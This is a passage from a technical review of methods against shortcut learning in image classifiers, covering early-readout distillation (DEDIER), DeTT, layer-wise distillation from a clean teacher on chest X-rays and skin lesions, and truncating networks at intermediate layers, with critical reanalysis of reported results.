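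A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), adds that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so predictivity and availability are hard to separate in ordinary datasets. In its Waterbirds test, a model without pretraining was less affected by the core feature. The paper also reports that the large majority of landbirds acted as a second shortcut, and that when several shortcuts affect the label, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others. An early readout might well have the same problem.

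One could measure what pretraining contributes by training the same architecture from random and from pretrained weights, and probing every block before, during and after training on the new dataset. The probes run before this training matter most, because they show which features the network had before it was exposed to biased labels.

### Group labels in the choice of layer

Almost all of these methods use group labels somewhere, even when training itself does not.

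| Method | What the group labels decide |
|---|---|
| Early readouts | Position of the readout, weighting settings, when to stop training |
| Classifiers on intermediate layers | Layer, learning rate, penalty on large weights |
| Deep feature reweighting | The balanced training set of the new classifier, and its penalty |
| SPARE, on the benchmarks | Epoch at which to cluster |
| DeNetDM | Settings of the deep and shallow networks |

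Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues say their method needs no shortcut labels, but they tuned both networks on a small unbiased validation set that had them. Such tuning can matter a great deal, as it did for JTT.

Using group labels to choose a layer doesn't inflate the test results as long as the test images are separate, but it makes it hard to tell how useful the layer would be to someone who doesn't know the shortcut. The choice is also noisy. The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 3 points, and a lead of one or two points over a neighbouring layer could easily be due to chance.

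Yang and colleagues came closest to doing without these group labels. On Restricted ImageNet, they looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and noticed that the network mistook many frogs for insects. Both often appeared among green leaves, which the network had learned to associate with insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the affected frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. Yang and colleagues labelled the backgrounds by hand only afterwards, to measure the result and tune the competing methods, but their method still needed people who could recognise the leaves as a shortcut.

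A fair test of the layers would fix the choice of layer in advance. Researchers could pick a layer on one dataset and use it unchanged on others, or compare selection by average accuracy with selection by WGA on the same network. Early readouts may need the labels least. Tiwari and colleagues report that the earliest position gave the largest gains, so researchers could simply place the readout after stage 1. Classifiers on intermediate layers are more likely to lose accuracy under a fixed choice, because their best position varies so much between datasets.

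## Distilling a small model with early readouts

Early readouts can identify images on which a shortcut fails, even if nobody has labelled the shortcut. Tiwari and colleagues used this to build a distillation method called DEDIER (Debiased Distillation using Early Readouts), which they presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2024. The student learns to match the teacher's final output, as in ordinary distillation, and the readouts only determine how much each training image counts.

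### How DEDIER works

The teacher is the GroupDRO-trained ResNet-50 and the student is a ResNet-18 that starts from ordinary pretrained weights. Tiwari and colleagues attach an auxiliary network to the student, for both image datasets at the end of stage 1 (5 of 18 layers). It consists of one residual block that leads to a label prediction, so it can compute more than the linear probes in their detection experiment. Training then runs as follows:

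1. Give every training image a weight of 1.
2. Train the student for one epoch on the weighted distillation loss.
3. Train the auxiliary network for one epoch to predict the original labels from the output of stage 1.
4. Run the auxiliary network on every training image. If its prediction is right, the image's weight is 1. If it is wrong, the weight is

w = exp(β × margin^α)

5. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds or 60 on CelebA.

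The margin is the readout's confidence margin, and the weight multiplies only the teacher-matching part of the loss:

student loss = sum over images of [(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × w × teacher-matching loss]

Tiwari and colleagues set λ to 1, which removes the cross-entropy term, so the student never trains on the labels directly. They use the labels only to train the auxiliary network and to decide which of its predictions are wrong.

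Suppose the readout gives an image of a duck in a forest a probability of 0.95 for "landbird" and 0.05 for "waterbird". The margin is 0.90, which gives a weight of about 53 with the Waterbirds settings. If the student's output for this image already closely matches the teacher's, the teacher-matching loss is near zero and the weight makes almost no difference. If the loss is 0.5, the image adds about 27 to the sum, as much as 53 unflagged images with the same loss.

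Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a separate network to make a fixed list of errors, whereas DEDIER uses the student's own errors and updates them after every epoch. DEDIER needs no second full network, and the student doesn't use the auxiliary network to make predictions, so the finished model is an ordinary ResNet-18.

### A nearly constant weight

Tiwari and colleagues present the graded weight as one of their two main ideas. They use it to reduce the influence of the readout's many false alarms, and α and β control how strongly. The margin cannot exceed 1, so the weight cannot exceed exp(β), which is 54.6 for β = 4. The exponent α determines how quickly the weight approaches that maximum as the margin grows.

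For Waterbirds they chose α = 0.05 and β = 4. Raising margins to such a small α removes most of the differences between them. A margin of 0.1 becomes 0.1^0.05 = 0.89, which gives a weight of exp(3.57) ≈ 35. A margin of 0.9 becomes 0.995, which gives a weight of about 53, so an error with nine times the margin gets only one and a half times the weight. Even a margin of 0.01 gives a weight of 24.

The next table shows the weights for each value of α they tried with β = 4. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy (WGA) they report for each value on Waterbirds.

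| α | Weight at margin 0.1 | Weight at margin 0.5 | Weight at margin 0.9 | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 53 | 54 | 90.3% |
| 0.05 | 35 | 48 | 53 | 90.3% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 42 | 52 | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 33 | 50 | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 17 | 44 | 89.5% |

A confident error counts more than twelve times as much as a hesitant one when α = 0.5, while all errors count nearly the same when α = 0.01. Yet WGA is no better with α = 0.5 than with α = 0.01, and the best and worst results came from neighbouring values of α. WGA varied by 1.9 points across the values of α, and repeated runs of the chosen setting had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so most of the variation could be chance. Changing β from 3 to 4.5, which raises the maximum weight from 20 to 90, moved WGA only between 89.7% and 90.3%.

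Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to its settings, and their results support this, but they give no evidence that grading by confidence helps. In the earlier example with 240 minority errors (margin 0.8) and 1,360 others (margin 0.2), weighting by the margin itself raised the minority share from 15% to 41%. The chosen DEDIER setting would raise it only to 19%, whereas α = 0.5 would raise it to 51%. If suppressing false alarms were important, α = 0.5 should have clearly performed best.

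The weights vary somewhat more with the margin on CelebA, where α = 0.1 and β = 3.5 give weights of 16 and 32 at margins of 0.1 and 0.9. The obvious control would be α = 0, which gives every error the same weight. Tiwari and colleagues did not include it, though α = 0.01 comes close.

### SimKD and DeTT

DEDIER's closest competitor copies part of the teacher instead of only its answers. It builds on SimKD, a general distillation method that isn't aimed at shortcuts. SimKD takes the teacher's final linear classifier, freezes it and uses it as the student's own. The student then only has to learn to supply that classifier with the right inputs:

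SimKD loss = average squared difference between P(student features) and teacher features

Both sets of features come from the penultimate layer. P is a *projector*, a few extra layers that turn the 512 feature maps of a ResNet-18 into the 2,048 that the ResNet-50's classifier expects. *DistilDoc* (2024) points out that the student needs both the projector and the teacher's classifier to make predictions, so they stay in the finished model. This adds about 2.6 million weights to the student with the projector used here.

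*Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) adapts SimKD to data with shortcuts. Last-layer retraining suggests that the final classifier matters a lot for avoiding a shortcut, so Lee and Lee reason that a debiased teacher's classifier should be worth keeping. Their method, DeTT, transplants that classifier as SimKD does and gives extra weight to images that a separate student-sized network gets wrong. They train that network by ERM and stop it early, after 60 epochs on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA.

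The transplant alone (SimKD) did badly on Waterbirds, with a WGA of 71.4% compared with 84.9% for plain distillation. Giving the errors extra weight raised WGA to 76.6% with a factor of 5, 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50, the largest factor tested. On CelebA, SimKD already had 89.0%, and the same three factors gave 88.0%, 88.3% and 89.5%.

The best factor for DeTT is close to the weights of 35 to 53 that DEDIER assigns on Waterbirds, so both methods multiply the loss on suspected images by roughly 50. They differ in how they find those images and in what the student has to match.

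### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table combines results from both papers. All students are ResNet-18s, some with the projector attached. The figures after ± show the spread over repeated runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 33.8% ± 3.57 | 44.1% ± 1.41 |
| JTT | 80.5% ± 0.53 | 77.8% ± 2.48 |
| GroupDRO, no teacher | 81.1% ± 1.60 | 86.4% ± 1.27 |
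| Plain distillation, λ = 1 | 84.9% ± 0.47 | 84.4% ± 1.15 |
| Plain distillation, fixed list of errors weighted by 50 | 86.3% ± 1.23 | 89.1% ± 2.17 |
| SimKD | 71.4% ± 2.15 | 89.0% ± 0.35 |
| DeTT | 87.5% ± 1.25 | 89.5% ± 0.71 |
| DEDIER | 89.8% ± 0.47 | 89.6% ± 1.67 |
| DEDIER's teacher | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| Teacher of the other distilled students | 90.8% | 90.7% |

DEDIER has the highest WGA of any student on both datasets. On CelebA its lead over DeTT is 0.1 points, far less than the spread, so the two are tied. On Waterbirds the lead is 2.3 points and probably real. Tiwari and colleagues also tested DEDIER on two text datasets. Its WGA was 78.3% on CivilComments and 78.9% on MultiNLI, both slightly above its teachers'.

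Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the teacher. Plain distillation, which uses no readouts, raises WGA by 51 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. DEDIER's weights add about 5 more points on each dataset.

The row with the fixed list of errors is the most useful for judging the early readouts themselves. Its method uses the same kind of loss as DEDIER but takes its errors from the final output of a separate network. Lee and Lee included it to test DeTT without the transplant, and Tiwari and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It reaches 89.1% on CelebA, so nearly all of DEDIER's gain over plain distillation there is possible without reading an early layer. On Waterbirds, DEDIER scores 3.5 points higher.

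These comparisons aren't exact because the competing students evidently learned from a different teacher. The figures that Tiwari and colleagues report for competing methods on the image datasets match those of Lee and Lee exactly, including the spreads, so they were evidently reused. DEDIER's student scores 1.6 points below its own teacher on Waterbirds and 0.4 below on CelebA, while DeTT's scores 3.3 and 1.2 points below its own.

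Lee and Lee also attached the projector to the students that don't need one, so that all students were the same size. The projector made little difference for most methods, but without it the result for ordinary training on Waterbirds dropped from 33.8% to 18.6%. The 33.8% is therefore not the result for a standard ResNet-18.

### Correcting the group names

The results for individual groups need some care because Tiwari and colleagues swap the names of the Waterbirds groups in their tables of both counts and percentages. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts in the same order, with landbirds and land backgrounds both coded as 0. Reading 0 as "waterbird" and "water" gives the swapped names. Lee and Lee's tables contain the same mistake, so it may have passed from one paper to the other.

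A separate error in the CelebA percentages swaps the figures for two groups, listing blond women as 44.0% of the training set and non-blond women as 14.0%. The table of counts is correct for these two groups and wrong only for blond men.

The wrong names also affect the accuracies. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the Waterbirds test images and waterbirds 22.2%, each split evenly between the backgrounds. If the printed names were right, the teacher's four group accuracies would average 91.8% over the test set. With the names swapped, they average 92.7%, close to the reported 92.6%. The same calculation with Lee and Lee's figures for ordinary training gives 75.0%, which matches the reported average exactly. The next table therefore uses the corrected names.

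| Waterbirds group | Ordinary training | SimKD | DeTT | DEDIER | DEDIER's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 94.4% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Landbird on water | 58.0% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 33.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

(DeTT's WGA of 87.5% is lower than any figure in its column because the worst group varied from run to run.)

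DEDIER's student does worst on waterbirds on water, where the background favors the right answer. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the student has stopped depending on the shortcut. Their argument still holds after the correction, because swapping both bird and background turns one group whose background matches the bird into the other. The remaining differences also depend more on the class than on the background. The student scores 4.3 points higher on landbirds than on waterbirds when the background matches the bird, and 1.5 points higher when it doesn't.

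DEDIER improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but whether it also improves average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Tiwari and colleagues count all test images equally, and half of those images contradict the shortcut. They report an average of 92.1% for DEDIER and 75.0% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, which would give 93.0% for DEDIER and 95.1% for ordinary training. DEDIER thus loses about 2 points on data like the training set, similar to the loss from other methods. On CelebA, the reported average is 2.7 points lower with DEDIER, at 93.2% compared with 95.9%.

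### Which images receive the weight

Tiwari and colleagues also report the average weight of the images in each group. Multiplying each average by the number of images in its group shows how the total weight is divided among the groups.

| Group | Share of training images | Mean weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 3.2 | 35% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 10.6 | 35% |
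| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 39.1 | 22% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 49.0 | 8% |
| Non-blond woman | 44.0% | 1.97 | 33% |
| Non-blond man | 41.1% | 1.28 | 20% |
| Blond woman | 14.1% | 7.75 | 41% |
| Blond man | 0.9% | 19.5 | 6% |

On Waterbirds, the two minority groups go from 5% of the images to 31% of the weight, with no group labels involved in computing it. The averages also reveal how often the readout was wrong. No weight can exceed 54.6, so a mean of 49.0 requires that the readout misclassified at least 90% of the waterbirds on land:

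minimum error rate = (49.0 − 1) ÷ (54.6 − 1) ≈ 0.90

The same calculation gives at least 71% for landbirds on water. Across both minority groups, the readout flagged at least three quarters of the 240 images on average.

Lee and Lee's fixed list caught fewer minority images than the early readout. Their reported group sizes after upweighting are consistent with a list of 225 images that includes 46 waterbirds on land and 59 landbirds on water, or 44% of the minority images. This estimate assumes that they added 100 copies of each listed image. They state a factor of 50, but the list would then contain more waterbirds on land than the dataset has. The difference in minority images caught is a plausible reason for DEDIER's lead on Waterbirds.

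However, the weights also correct for class imbalance. Waterbirds on water get three times the weight of landbirds on land, although the background helps in both groups, because the readout makes more errors on the rarer class. Waterbirds make up 23% of the images but get 43% of the weight. On CelebA, blond people make up 15% of the images and get 47% of the weight, so DEDIER comes close to balancing the two classes. Most of the added weight goes to blond women, whom the shortcut doesn't harm.

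When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA, balancing the classes alone helped. Class balancing, which requires only class labels, may also account for some of DEDIER's 5-point gain on CelebA. Comparing DEDIER with a student distilled with balanced classes but no readouts would show how much, but Tiwari and colleagues did not make this comparison.

It is also unclear how much the student benefits from updating the image weights after every epoch. Tiwari and colleagues credit these updates for the gain in average accuracy. The readout becomes less confident in its errors on minority images during training, but with α = 0.05, a drop in margin from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers an image's weight only from 53 to 48. The weight can change substantially only when the readout starts to classify the image correctly, and it continues to misclassify most minority images. A student trained with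 image weights fixed after the first few epochs might do just as well.

### Readouts at different depths

Tiwari and colleagues moved the readout to later stages of the student and trained on Waterbirds again. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) tended to fall as the readout moved deeper, and each of the first three stages gave better results than the end of stage 4 (17 of 18 layers). When they chose the position by validation accuracy, they also selected stage 1 for both image datasets.

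This is the most direct evidence that an early position is useful for training, but it doesn't show why. A later readout makes fewer errors on minority images, so fewer of them get extra weight, and this difference between early and later readouts should grow as the student learns to match its debiased teacher. An early readout may work better simply because it keeps flagging these images. One could test this by flagging the same number of images at each position, for instance the 500 for which the readout gives the true class the lowest probability.

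The early and late layers of Lee and Lee's GroupDRO teacher also differed. They plotted its activations with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together in two dimensions. In the shallowest layer they plotted, the images separated by background. Only the penultimate layer's averaged output showed a clear separation by bird. Two-dimensional plots can mislead, but this network's WGA was 90.8%, so a network can apparently separate images by background in its early layers and still classify the birds well. This helps DEDIER because the readout can continue to find the minority images after the student has improved.

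### A follow-up with a different measure of confidence

Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, tried to improve DEDIER by replacing the confidence margin. They note that an early readout can be overconfident and propose to estimate its uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. This treats the weights of the readout's last layer as a normal distribution around their trained values instead of as fixed numbers. Sampling from it gives many slightly different predictions for one example. Averaging them gives probabilities p, whose entropy sets the weight:

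H = −(sum over classes c of p_c × log p_c)

w = exp(β × H^α)

Entropy is high when the readout has low confidence, so the new formula reverses the original idea. Suppose one wrong prediction has probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07, and another has 0.55 and 0.45. DEDIER gives more weight to the first because its margin is larger (0.86 versus 0.10), while the new formula gives more weight to the second because its entropy is higher (0.69 versus 0.25). The published algorithm also applies the new formula to every example, including those that the readout classifies correctly. A duck in a forest that the readout confidently misclassifies as a landbird would get less weight than a blurred picture of any bird.

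The experiments do not show whether this helps with shortcuts. Fasth and Singh used only MultiNLI, a text dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they report only average accuracy, not WGA, so their results do not measure fairness between groups. Their student reached 83.5% with the readout on the third of its six layers and 83.2% with the readout on the last, compared with 83.0% for the baseline student. The new method's teacher was also more accurate than the baseline's (84.5% compared with 84.1%), which could account for most of the gain. Fasth and Singh call for tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

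### What depends on the teacher and on group labels

DEDIER uses no group labels to train the student, but its GroupDRO teacher needs them for every training image. Tiwari and colleagues' results table marks the teacher as trained without group labels, which contradicts their description of it. Someone who has those labels could also use them to weight the images during distillation, instead of inferring the groups from a readout.

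The method makes more sense when the labels are no longer available. Lee and Lee describe a case where one party trains the teacher on annotated data but cannot share the annotations for privacy reasons. They also trained a student to match the teacher's features on ImageNet photographs, without any Waterbirds or CelebA images. The student's WGA was 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA, higher on both than JTT, which trains on the actual datasets.

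Group labels also guided the choice of settings and the stopping point, through validation WGA. The values that Tiwari and colleagues list for α, β, the readout's position, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights allow

5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720

combinations. Since α and β hardly mattered on Waterbirds, someone without group labels could probably fix them in advance. The learning rate and the stopping point may be harder to choose, as they were for JTT, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report results with settings chosen by average accuracy.

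It is less certain how well DEDIER would work with a biased teacher. DEDIER trains the student to match the teacher especially closely on the flagged images. If the teacher mistakes a duck in a forest for a landbird, a weight of 50 reinforces the mistake, and with λ = 1 no label counteracts it. Much would depend on how long the teacher had trained. Sagawa and colleagues found that a fully trained ERM network classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, so its outputs on the flagged images would be right, and DEDIER might work somewhat like JTT. With a strong penalty on large weights, an ERM network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, and a student trained on its outputs for that group would mostly copy errors.

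Tiwari and colleagues tested only GroupDRO teachers on images. Lee and Lee repeated their own experiments with a weaker teacher, trained with JTT.

| Model | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| JTT teacher (ResNet-50) | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| Plain distillation, λ = 1 | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| SimKD | 65.2% | 73.9% |
| DeTT | 77.0% | 78.9% |
| JTT student, no teacher | 80.5% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, the JTT teacher's WGA was about 5 points below the GroupDRO teacher's, but the students' WGA fell much further, by 11 points with plain distillation and 10.5 with DeTT. A ResNet-18 trained by JTT without a teacher did better than all three distilled students. Lee and Lee observed that DeTT's student reached 100% training accuracy in every group and suspect that it overfitted the teacher's features. Plain distillation matches outputs instead of features, and its student's WGA fell just as much,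 so DEDIER, which also matches outputs, might not avoid the problem.

Other work gives little reason to expect that a student can correct a biased teacher. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) combined ten teachers and adjusted their influence to protect the worst-performing group. When all ten were biased, the method brought no significant gain, probably because the teachers made similar mistakes.

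The broadest independent study, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, covers eight debiasing methods besides ERM, on text datasets as well as Waterbirds and CelebA. It doesn't include DEDIER, so it can't serve as a replication. Students kept more of their teacher's robustness when the two were close in size, and a larger teacher did not reliably help. On average, distilling a small model gave almost the same worst-case accuracy as training it directly with a debiasing method. In Lee and Lee's experiments, plain distillation beat a GroupDRO student by 4 points on Waterbirds but was 2 points behind on CelebA.

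Matching only the teacher's outputs may be the weak point. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) compared distillation methods as a growing share of the training images contained added handwritten digits that acted as a shortcut. Under heavy contamination, methods that match the teacher layer by layer generally held up better than basic distillation from outputs. One of them, SubDistill, stayed above 90% accuracy with half of the data contaminated, though others lost up to 20 points. DEDIER reads an early layer of the student but takes only final outputs from the teacher, so it doesn't use any information about the bird in the teacher's intermediate layers.

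## Other routes from intermediate layers to a debiased model

Boland and colleagues train a teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, then train a student to match the teacher at several intermediate layers. Uselis and Oh's classifiers suggest a simpler way to get a smaller model, by cutting the network off at the layer where a probe does best.

### Matching a clean teacher layer by layer

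The experiments use the chest X-rays with planted noise or squares, the shortcuts that raised layer confidence at different depths, and skin lesion photographs altered in the same way. In the main runs, the teacher and the student are both ResNet-18s. Boland and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images, about 580 X-rays or 224 lesion photographs, and leave them unaltered for the teacher. The student gets the other 80%, in which the shortcut accompanies the disease. Training runs as follows:

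1. Train the teacher on the clean images, freeze it, and fit linear probes to its intermediate layers.
2. Train the student for one epoch on the images with the shortcut, using the loss below.
3. Freeze the student and refit its own probes to predict the disease.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the validation loss has stopped improving for 15 epochs.

student loss = cross-entropy + sum over matched layers of KL(student's probe, teacher's probe)

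KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sum also includes the two networks' final outputs. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and contains the planted noise. The teacher's training data never paired the noise with disease, so its probe on an early layer might give a disease probability of 0.55. If the student's probe gives 0.95, the divergence is 0.41. If it gives 0.60, the divergence is only 0.005. The loss therefore penalizes the student when its early layers make the noise easy to read as a sign of disease, even though using the noise still lowers the cross-entropy.

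Like the feature sieve, this method alternates between refitting a readout and changing the layers below it, but it pushes the readout's output towards the teacher's probabilities rather than equal probabilities for every class. DEDIER uses an early layer only to set each image's weight.

A ResNet-18 has 17 intermediate layers to match. Boland and colleagues match only a random subset, which they draw anew in every epoch, separately for the teacher and the student, and pair in order of depth. The paired layers can be at different positions, so the two networks can have different architectures.

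### Final outputs compared with intermediate layers

The main measure is a gap between two true positive rates (TPR), where the TPR is the share of diseased images that the model detects:

gap = |TPR on images that follow the shortcut − TPR on images that break it|

Here the first set contains collapsed lungs with the planted shortcut and the second contains those without it. With five intermediate layers matched, the student detected 94.2% of collapsed lungs in noisy X-rays and 56.5% in the others, a gap of 0.377. A model that called every image diseased would have a gap of zero, so the gap needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy. The AUCs below are for test images in which the shortcut is equally common in both classes.

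| Training on CheXpert | Noise: gap | Noise: AUC | Fixed square: gap | Fixed square: AUC | Random square: gap | Random square: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 0.489 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.991 | 0.554 |
| Distillation, final output only | 0.831 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.640 | 0.424 | 0.684 |
| Distillation, five intermediate layers added | 0.377 | 0.689 | 0.079 | 0.747 | 0.032 | 0.762 |
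| Distillation, all 17 intermediate layers added | 0.272 | 0.694 | 0.083 | 0.742 | 0.028 | 0.762 |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 0.131 | 0.709 | 0.020 | 0.755 | 0.015 | 0.752 |

Matching five intermediate layers as well as the final output reduced the gap far more than matching the final output alone. On the lesion photographs, the gap fell from 0.813 to 0.068 for noise and from 0.617 to 0.038 for the fixed square. For the random square, the paper prints the same gaps for both datasets, apparently by mistake. Matching more than five layers made little difference.

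However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of matching intermediate layers from the effect of giving the teacher more weight. Boland and colleagues set the weights in the loss to 1, so each matched layer adds another term that pulls the student towards the teacher. Matching only the final output adds one such term to the cross-entropy, which is roughly ordinary distillation with λ = 0.5. Matching five intermediate layers as well brings the total to six terms. Tiwari and colleagues' Waterbirds students gained 17 points of worst-group accuracy (WGA) when λ rose from 0.5 to 1, without any matching of intermediate layers. A fairer control would match only the final output, but with six times the weight. Matching layers also did better in the 2026 study of subtask distillation, but that result doesn't show how much of the difference in the table comes from the layers and how much from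 the extra weight.

A small gap can also have more than one cause. On noisy lesion photographs, the student's gap was 0.068, compared with 0.409 for the network trained on clean data. Unlike that network, the student had trained on noisy malignant lesions, so it probably learned to classify images degraded by noise as well as to ignore the noise as a clue.

### Other methods and other hospitals

The method's lead was large when the shortcut was nearly perfect. With a 95% correlation between the fixed square and the label on CheXpert, the student's gap was 0.089, compared with 0.946 for Just Train Twice (JTT) and 0.978 for GroupDRO. Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings for these methods without tuning them for the new data. GroupDRO is known to fail without the right penalty or stopping point, and its gap here was larger than that of ordinary training (0.912), so it might do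 better with tuning.

At a correlation of 75%, the student had only a small lead for noise on CheXpert, with a gap of 0.364 compared with 0.380 for MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and 0.445 for ordinary training. The student's gap was almost the same at correlations of 75% and 100%, while the other methods' gaps were much smaller at 75% than at 100%. For the random square, CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, did slightly better than the student (0.055 compared with 0.061) and needed no clean images.

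The students also did well on images from other sources. The X-ray test set had 1,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, 500 with a collapsed lung and 500 without any finding. The lesion test set had 69 images of each class from Fitzpatrick17k, another collection of skin photographs. Neither set contained a planted shortcut, so these tests measure whether the students learned to recognize the disease, not whether they resist the shortcut when it is present.

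| Test set (AUC) | Shortcut in training | Ordinary training | Distilled student | Ordinary training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Noise | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.737 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Fixed square | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.737 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Random square | 0.688 | 0.763 | 0.737 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Noise | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Fixed square | 0.557 | 0.697 | 0.677 |
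| Fitzpatrick17k | Random square | 0.556 | 0.666 | 0.677 |

On the X-rays, the student matched or slightly beat the network trained on clean data. The lesion results are less reliable, since an AUC near 0.7 from 138 images has a standard error of about 0.04. Oddly, the network trained with noise did no better than chance on unaltered lesion photographs from its own source (AUC 0.498) but scored 0.645 on the unfamiliar collection.

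Boland and colleagues also tested synthetic brain scans in which a change in the shape of a brain region matched the disease label 65% of the time. The validation scans had the same bias as the training scans, so they gave no indication of when to stop training. The student's gap was still significantly smaller than with ordinary training, but significantly larger than with training on unbiased scans. This test is harder and more realistic than the one with squares, but the teacher again learned from unbiased versions of the scans, which nobody would have for a real shortcut.

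### What the teacher contributes

Boland and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the teacher needs to be trained on the task. In one, the teacher was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with no medical training. In the other, they removed the teacher and pushed every intermediate probe towards equal probabilities, which is close to applying the feature sieve at many layers at once.

| Source of the targets, CheXpert | Noise: gap | Noise: AUC | Fixed square: gap | Fixed square: AUC | Random square: gap | Random square: AUC |
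|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained on clean X-rays | 0.377 | 0.689 | 0.079 | 0.747 | 0.034 | 0.763 |
| ImageNet teacher | 0.285 | 0.633 | 0.239 | 0.660 | 0.115 | 0.684 |
| Equal probabilities, no teacher | 0.351 | 0.635 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.140 | 0.673 |

The specialist teacher gave the best AUC in every column, and also on the lesion photographs. Its advantage on the gap is much less clear. With noise on CheXpert, both replacements had smaller gaps, although results varied widely between runs.

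The bottom row may be the paper's most useful result. Discouraging confident predictions in the intermediate layers reduced the gap for the fixed square from 1.000 to 0.109 without any clean training images. Using only the clean teacher's final output left a much larger gap of 0.662. Much of the debiasing therefore seems to come from interfering with the intermediate layers, and the teacher's knowledge seems mainly to help the student recognise the disease. However, the shortcut was balanced across the classes in the validation images, so this method still used some knowledge of the shortcut to decide when to stop training.

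### The price of clean images

The method needs clean data that the competing methods in the tables did not get. To collect such data for a real shortcut, someone has to know what the shortcut is and find images without it.

Boland and colleagues tested how clean the teacher's images have to be by adding the shortcut to 5%, 10% or 15% of the images of collapsed lungs and to none of the healthy ones. With the random square, even 15% did the student little harm. With noise or the fixed square, 5%, or only about 15 images, was enough to make the student noticeably worse. They sensibly recommend removing the most obvious shortcuts first, but their faint noise was among the most harmful and a person could easily miss it.

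The teacher can be trained on few images. With 5% of the lesion data, or 56 photographs, the student's gap was still substantially smaller than with ordinary training, and both the gap and the AUC improved as the teacher was given 10% and then 20% of the data. A teacher can also be trained on another hospital's X-rays, though it then needs more of them. The paper compares about 400 images from MIMIC-CXR with about 140 from CheXpert, and describes the 140 as 10% of the training set. However, it also lists 2,914 images in that set, 10% of which would be 291, so the difference may be smaller than reported.

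These results don't establish that distillation is the best use of the clean images. The obvious alternative is to train on them alone and use the teacher as the finished model. Another is to refit the last layer of the ordinarily trained network on them, as in deep feature reweighting (DFR). Boland and colleagues include neither among the competing methods. An appendix plots the teachers' scores, but only to show how contamination affects them. If a teacher trained on 580 clean X-rays already had an AUC near the student's 0.747, the other 2,300 images would have added little.

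The published results allow a rough check on a third option, adding the clean images to the ordinary training set. About 80% of the collapsed lungs would then carry the shortcut, which is between the paper's 75% and 85% correlation settings. For the fixed square, the gaps at those two settings were 0.387 and 0.735 with ordinary training, and 0.329 and 0.624 with GroupDRO. The student's gap was only 0.079, so pooling the images would probably not have worked as well.

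The experiments also don't show that the method can compress a large model. The main runs used the same architecture for both networks, and the others paired a simpler teacher with a deeper student. An AlexNet teacher raised a ResNet-18's AUC on X-rays with the fixed square from 0.53 to 0.74, and a ResNet-18 teacher raised a DenseNet-121's from 0.52 to 0.69. In their standard versions, these students have fewer weights than their teachers (about 61 million for AlexNet, 12 million for ResNet-18 and 8 million for DenseNet-121), but they need more computation per image. This arrangement makes sense for hospitals because a small clean dataset suits a simple teacher. Testing compression would require a large debiased teacher and a student that runs faster.

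### Cutting the network short

Uselis and Oh get a smaller model by truncating the network, without distilling it into a student. They choose an intermediate layer, run the network only up to that layer, and use the probe's output as the prediction. The remaining layers keep their original weights.

They point out that this avoids unnecessary computation but do not measure the savings. These can be estimated from the architecture, and the table gives the number of weights and multiplications that remain in a standard network for 224 × 224 pixel images, excluding the classifier or probe.

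| Cut after | ResNet-18: weights | ResNet-18: multiplications | ResNet-50: weights | ResNet-50: multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 0.7 million (6%) | 55% | 1.4 million (6%) | 44% |
| Stage 3 | 2.8 million (25%) | 77% | 8.5 million (36%) | 80% |
| Stage 4 (no cut) | 11.2 million | 100% | 23.5 million | 100% |

Cutting a ResNet after stage 3 saves much more memory than time. It removes three quarters of the weights in a ResNet-18 and nearly two thirds in a ResNet-50, but only about a fifth of the multiplications. Late stages have many weights because they have many feature maps, but they need relatively little computation because those maps are small.

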